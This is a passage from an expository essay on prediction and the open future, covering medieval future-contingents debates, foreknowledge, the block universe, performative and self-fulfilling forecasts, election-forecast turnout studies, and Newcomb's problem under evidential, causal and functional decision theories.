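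Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Around 1380 the English logician Richard Lavenham listed the options. One can accept the conclusion, deny that a coming event was always going to happen, deny that it either will or won't happen, or deny that every truth about the past is necessary.

### What the replies cost

MacFarlane sets up the problem with two courses of events, one with a battle and one without, that are both objectively possible, not just possible as far as we know. If determinism is true, only one of them is objectively possible, and the state of the world tonight already settles whether there will be a battle.

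Aristotle's reply is ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Future Contingents*. Many readers have taken him to mean that neither statement about the battle is true or false yet. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed this idea into a logic with a third value, "undetermined". But in his logic, "there will be a battle or there won't" is also undetermined, although it seems obviously true. The 2011 version of the encyclopedia's *Future Contingents* notes the logician Arthur Prior's objection that Aristotle himself thought the combined statement was already true.

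Prior preferred to call a prediction false unless the event is already inevitable. On this view, if Tuesday's weather in London is still open on Monday, a prediction made on Monday that it will be sunny there on Tuesday is false, even if Tuesday turns out sunny. The view also leaves no way to say that it *will* be sunny without saying that it must be.

William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher, held that one of the two statements about the battle is already true, but that this doesn't make it necessary. He distinguished truths that are really about the past, which philosophers now call hard facts, from truths that only appear to be, which they call soft facts. A fleet's departure from harbour yesterday is a hard fact. If there will be a battle tomorrow, it was true yesterday that there would be one in two days, but this is a soft fact because it depends on what happens tomorrow.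 Only hard facts are now beyond anyone's control, so the Master Argument's first statement is false. Critics object that something must have made the prediction true yesterday, and that this must have been a hard fact.

Richmond Thomason's reply uses a branching tree of possible futures. Under his method, called supervaluation, a statement is true now if it is true on every branch, false if false on every branch, and otherwise neither. Suppose there is a battle on seven of ten branches. "There will be a battle" is neither true nor false, but "there will be a battle or there won't" is true, because it holds on all ten. The drawback is that an "either-or" statement can be true although neither part is. Before a truly random lottery draw, it would be true that some ticket will win, but not true of any particular ticket that it will.

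The table shows how each reply treats a battle that is still an open possibility.

| Reply | "There will be a battle" | "There will be a battle or there will be none" |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Prior | False | False |
| Ockham | True or false already | True |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false yet | True |

The choice of theory affects what a forecast's probability refers to. On Prior's view, the probability that "it will rain tomorrow" is true tonight would be the probability that rain is already inevitable. If the weather is still open, that probability is zero, even when the forecaster is right to say 70%. The forecaster's number is better understood as the probability that it turns out to rain tomorrow. Everyone in this debate can agree tomorrow evening on whether it rained, so people can score forecasts without choosing a theory. MacFarlane's own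 theory allows for both the earlier and the later assessment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, yesterday's statement that today would be sunny is true when assessed today, but was not true when assessed yesterday.

Ockham's reply makes yesterday's truth depend on tomorrow's battle, but this dependence isn't backward influence. Suppose that on Monday a weather service stores a 70% forecast of rain for Tuesday, and it rains. Tuesday's rain makes it true that Monday's forecaster favoured the right outcome, so that is a soft fact about Monday. The rain doesn't change the stored number, which is a hard fact about Monday and would still be 70% if Tuesday had been dry.

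### Infallible foreknowledge

Medieval philosophers worried more about a version of the argument that involves God's knowledge. It can be put as follows:

1. Yesterday, God believed that there would be a sea battle tomorrow.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what God believed yesterday.
3. God cannot be mistaken, so necessarily, if God believed it, there will be a battle.
4. Therefore, nobody can now do anything about the battle.

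If K stands for God's belief, this argument has the form □K and □(K → B), therefore □B. It is valid in standard modal logic and doesn't commit the modal fallacy, because K is itself necessary. It is also harder to reject than Diodorus's argument, because a belief someone held yesterday looks more like a hard fact than the truth of a prediction does.

Open theists reject the first premise and say that God doesn't know how an open choice will go. Prior also thought that not even God could know a free choice before the person made it. Craig (2013), in *Perils of the Open Road*, replies that foreknowledge doesn't take away anyone's freedom, so denying foreknowledge doesn't protect freedom. Ockham and Lavenham rejected the general principle behind the second premise. On their view, what God knew yesterday about a free choice depends on what the person will choose. The sixteenth-century Jesuit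 Luis de Molina added that God knows what each person would freely do in any circumstances. In his view, God knows whether Peter would betray Christ, even though Peter could do the opposite.

An ordinary forecast can't take the place of God's belief in this argument. Last night's 95% forecast of rain is a hard fact, so it satisfies the second premise. But the third premise would require that the forecast could not have been made unless rain followed, and about five in every hundred such forecasts are followed by a dry day. At 99.9999%, failures would be rarer but still possible.

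A perfect record isn't enough either. A forecaster who is wrong once in 1,000 forecasts on average still has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If determinism were true, Laplace's intelligence could never be wrong, but the state of the world and the laws of nature would determine whether it rains even if nobody did the calculation.

If the argument from foreknowledge succeeded, it would show only that nobody can prevent the battle, not that the battle caused the belief that it would happen. Ockham's reply makes an earlier belief depend on a later event, which is at least close to backward influence. But Ockham was trying to explain how an infallible God could know free choices, whereas forecasters get their numbers from barometers and past records.

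### The block universe

Many philosophers think past, present and future events are equally real, much as distant places are as real as nearby ones. On this view, called the block universe, tomorrow's rain already exists in the sense that it has a place in time.

Physics offers some support. Hoefer (2023), in *Notes to Causal Determinism*, points out that no physical theory's description of the world picks out "the present", and that relativity undermines the idea of a present shared by all observers. By relativity's usual definition of "at the same time", someone walking towards the Andromeda galaxy at 5 km/h and someone sitting still disagree by about four days over what is happening there now, because the galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

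Tomorrow's rain could exist, as it does in a block universe, without affecting anything tonight. Sydney and Edinburgh both exist, but a shower in Sydney doesn't make Edinburgh wet. Tonight's low pressure can still lead to both tonight's forecast and tomorrow's rain. A block universe also doesn't require determinism. It could contain the decay of a particular atom at 3:15 tomorrow even if no earlier state determined that decay.

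The block universe may seem to conflict with the feeling that the future is open. Russell traced this feeling mainly to memory, which gives people knowledge of the past but not of the future. Lewis disagrees, because people know a great deal about the future, and their ignorance of much of the past doesn't make it seem open. He thinks the future is open in the sense that it depends on what people do now. *The Open Future* (Loss 2019) contrasts Lewis's view with theories on which openness is a feature of reality itself.

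On Lewis's account, the future can be open in a block universe, even a deterministic one. Tomorrow's crop, frozen or healthy, is part of the block, but its condition still depends on whether the fruit grower protects it tonight. The frost forecast the grower read this evening doesn't depend on the crop's condition or on whether the grower protects it.

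## What if a forecast changes the outcome, or predicts a choice?

Publishing a forecast of what people will do can change the outcome it describes. A frost forecast, by contrast, can't change the temperature, though a grower who acts on it can save the crop.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Merton imagines a sound American bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but makes people behave in a way that makes it come true. He points out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit.

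People may then treat the outcome as proof that they were right. Merton's main example is white trade unionists who saw Black workers as strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions. Shut out of other jobs, many Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, those workers virtually stopped breaking strikes, which suggests that the exclusion had produced the behaviour.

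A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast may look wrong, even if it was right about what would have happened without them.

In all these cases, causes come before their effects. The rumour comes first, then the withdrawals, then the bank's collapse. Raising the forecast probability of rain won't make it rain, but publishing a high enough probability that a bank will fail might well cause it to fail.

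### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a popular website publishes a probability, q, that a concert will sell out. The higher the number, the more people hurry to buy tickets, so the actual probability after publication is

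r = 0.2 + 0.5q

If the website publishes 20%, the probability becomes 30%. If it corrects the forecast to 30%, the probability becomes 35%, and a forecast of 35% raises it to 37.5%. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 40%. Setting r equal to q gives 0.5q = 0.2, so 40% is the only forecast that stays calibrated after publication.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes that result from using it. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using them, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. The settings θ* are stable if

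θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, when Z comes from D(θ*)

A model is stable if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its use would leave it unchanged. "Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is sufficiently well behaved and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model.

A stable forecast need not have the best score. For the concert, the expected Brier score is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q:

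| Published forecast | Actual probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The website gets its best expected score by publishing 0%, even though the concert then has a 20% chance of selling out. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Here the website can improve its score by publishing a forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

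Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error once its effect on the outcomes is included. In a similar example with a biased coin, they find that the stable and optimal models are the same only if the prediction has no effect on the coin. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest expected error.

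Sometimes no calibrated forecast exists. Suppose officials take emergency measures whenever the published chance of a large outbreak is at least 50%, and the measures cut the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. This can happen only because the response is abrupt. If the actual chance r changes continuously with the published chance q, its graph must meet the line r = q somewhere from 0 to 1, so at least one forecast is calibrated. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces research on forecasts that affect outcomes back to work by the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon in the 1950s.

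There can also be more than one calibrated forecast. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published probability of failure is below 20%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be calibrated, but publishing the second would make the bank likely to fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape outcomes and still pass a broad class of tests that compare them with those outcomes. To measure a forecast's effect, researchers have to compare what happens when people see different forecasts.

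### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Before the 2016 American presidential election, published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning. After she lost, some people wondered whether her supporters had seen these forecasts and decided they didn't need to vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on how such forecasts affect voters.

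In one study, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. They saw A's expected vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. The researchers derived both numbers from the same simulated polls, so a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

People who saw the 55% share expected A to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%, a landslide. Across all the races, people who saw a chance of winning were also more certain about the result, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of them confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among those who saw only the chance, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of it.

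About 93% of people said they would vote, whichever numbers they saw, so this experiment could hardly detect an effect on turnout. In the other experiment, the researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote, and they understood that voting would improve their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

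Players voted less often when the stated chance of winning was further from 50%. A chance 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. Vote shares had no statistically significant effect, but the estimated effects per point were similar, at 0.17 for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share. Vote shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, so the experiment measured their effect much less precisely.

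The players weren't strictly maximising their winnings. Since winning was worth $4 more than losing, a $1 vote made financial sense only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling players that their group had about 512 members rather than about 32 made no detectable difference. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people rely on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

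The game doesn't show which candidate would benefit from such forecasts. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from those on the trailing team. If both sides lose voters equally, the winner stays the same. They suggest that forecasts hurt Clinton based on other evidence, including the left-leaning audiences of forecasting websites. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, they acknowledge that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts played a decisive role in 2016.

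Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight objected that people in the experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. The paper on the experiment contains some evidence for this, because people who saw an 87% chance put A's likelihood of winning at only 69.9% on average, though they overestimated the margin of victory. Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and wrote that he saw no evidence of underconfidence. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that turnout depends on how close people think the race is, in which case overestimating the margin could still keep them at home. Silver replied that the experiment hadn't tested this.

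Oleg Urminsky doubts the conclusion about turnout, though his own experiments with Luxi Shen also found that probabilities lead people to exaggerate the margin. Across four studies with 854 people in total, he and Shen found no significant effect on intentions to vote (p = 0.13). Urminsky adds that people misjudge the margin only slightly in close races, and that in one-sided races, where they misjudge it badly, many more people would have to stay at home to change the result. A co-author of *Projecting Confidence* replied that people give up nothing by saying they will vote, which is why the team had designed the game.

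Studies of real elections give mixed results. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that showed voters poll results suggesting either a close or a one-sided race for governor in 2010. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout. But Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that messages designed to make an election seem closer increased turnout.

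In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed real forecasts to 1,327 people during the 2022 US elections for governor and found that the forecasts slightly increased people's intentions to take part. None of these three studies measured how a published chance of winning affects actual turnout, so the size of that effect is unknown.

There is better evidence that people misunderstand margins. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 2,934 French voters a real forecast of their 2022 presidential election in different formats. Seeing only the candidates' chances of reaching the second round raised people's estimates of Emmanuel Macron's first-round vote by nearly 5 percentage points, and seeing only projected vote shares lowered them by about as much. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out, and people were better at naming the two candidates who would go through.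 In the American experiment, though, people who saw both numbers still exaggerated the margin.

Traders also react to forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The price of a Republican win on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50%, and American government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. A market price that follows a forecast does not independently confirm it.

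### Newcomb's problem

Voters and traders can respond to a forecast only if they see it. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known philosophical puzzle about prediction, the chooser learns the prediction only after choosing. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restates it in Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

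There are two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has already measured the state of the person's brain and predicted the choice. It put $1 million in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

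| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The expected values, conditional on each choice, are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

This seems like a strong reason to take one box. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table.

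Newcomb's problem requires only a predictor slightly better than chance, not the infallible foreknowledge that troubled medieval philosophers. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box and taking both have the same expected value when 1,000,000a = 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a), which gives a = 0.5005. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both.

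Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine with a view on Newcomb's problem, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the problem was impossible or contradictory. But professional philosophers leaned toward taking both boxes in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both and 31.2% choosing one.

### Three theories of rational choice

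Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it, so it recommends taking one box. The best argument for this is that people who take one box end up with more money. If 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the first group will get $99 million in total and the second $1.1 million. Someone with no reason to think they are an exception should expect to do about as well as the others who make the same choice.

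*Two-boxing is irrational* adds that people who expect to take both boxes can't explain what they are trying to achieve. They expect to get only $1,000. Their one remaining aim is to get more than they would have got by taking one box, and the paper argues that this can't justify the choice.

In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what it would cause. Let c be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000c, and taking both has one of $1,000,000c + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever c is, because the choice can't change what is in the box. Nozick imagines that the far side of the second box is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week. If this person wanted the chooser to get as much money as possible, they would hope the chooser took both boxes, whatever was inside.

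Supporters of causal decision theory accept that people who take one box usually end up richer. Their reply, according to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that the predictor has chosen to reward people disposed to choose irrationally. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, thought the usual calculation in favor of taking one box compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when it should compare what one person would get from each choice.

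Many of Gardner's other readers objected that the argument for taking both boxes treats the contents of the box as independent of the choice, even though the two are strongly correlated. The wartime argument against air-raid shelters had a similar flaw, because it ignored the effect of taking shelter on who survives.

Nozick argues that a choice's correlation with a bad outcome is not enough reason to avoid the choice. He imagines someone who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes early death and also inclines people towards academic life. The son would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. Choosing academic life would be evidence that he has it, but it would be absurd to play baseball to avoid having inherited it. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that the son can notice his own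 inclinations before he chooses, so the choice gives him no further evidence about his genes.

Functional decision theory, developed by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends one box but not baseball. It belongs to a family of theories, described in the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem*, on which people should choose as if they were deciding the output of their own decision procedure. Two calculators with the same program will both give 56 for 7 × 8, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a prediction made by working through a person's reasoning depends on the same procedure as the person's choice. If the procedure's output is "one box", that will be both the prediction and the choice, and the person gets the million.

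The theories also differ in a variant where the predictor ignores people's reasoning and tests only for a gene that most people who take one box carry, and where the chooser can't find out whether they have the gene.

| Decision | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor works out the person's reasoning | One box | Both | One box |
| Predictor tests only for a gene | One box | Both | Both |
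| Nozick's career choice, if inclinations give no clue | Baseball | Academic life | Academic life |

To compare the two options under functional decision theory, people must consider what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can give only one output, and there is no generally accepted way to reason about the impossible alternatives.

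The disagreement can also arise without an extraordinary predictor. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two people who must each decide whether to cooperate, without contacting each other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But if they think alike, one person's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Conditional probabilities can then favour cooperating, while causal probabilities favour refusing.

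### The prediction comes first

Some of Gardner's readers thought that a real case of Newcomb's problem might force people to accept backward influence. Newcomb suggested a difficulty. Suppose the predictor writes down a whole number, and the person gets the million only if it is prime. A choice can't make a number prime. Nozick answers that a believer in backward influence could say the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime.

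None of the three theories requires the choice to affect the earlier prediction. The state of the person's brain before the predictor fills the boxes leads to both the prediction and the later choice, so the predictor can be right 99% of the time. The theories agree on this, but disagree about whether a rational person should consider the choice's effects, what the choice is evidence of, or what follows from the procedure behind it.

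If the choice caused the earlier prediction, causal decision theory would also recommend taking one box, because doing so would be a way to get the million. Even if it didn't, the theory's supporters can agree that before the brain scan it makes sense to become the kind of person who takes one box, because that would affect what the predictor finds. Several of Gardner's readers said their choice would depend on whether the predictor had made its prediction before they began to think about the problem.

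A coin toss could separate the choice from its usual causes, as in the test with the cancelled trains. If a stranger tossed a coin after the predictor had filled the boxes, and used it to decide which boxes the person took, a predictor who did not expect the toss would be right only about half the time, provided the toss did not affect the past.
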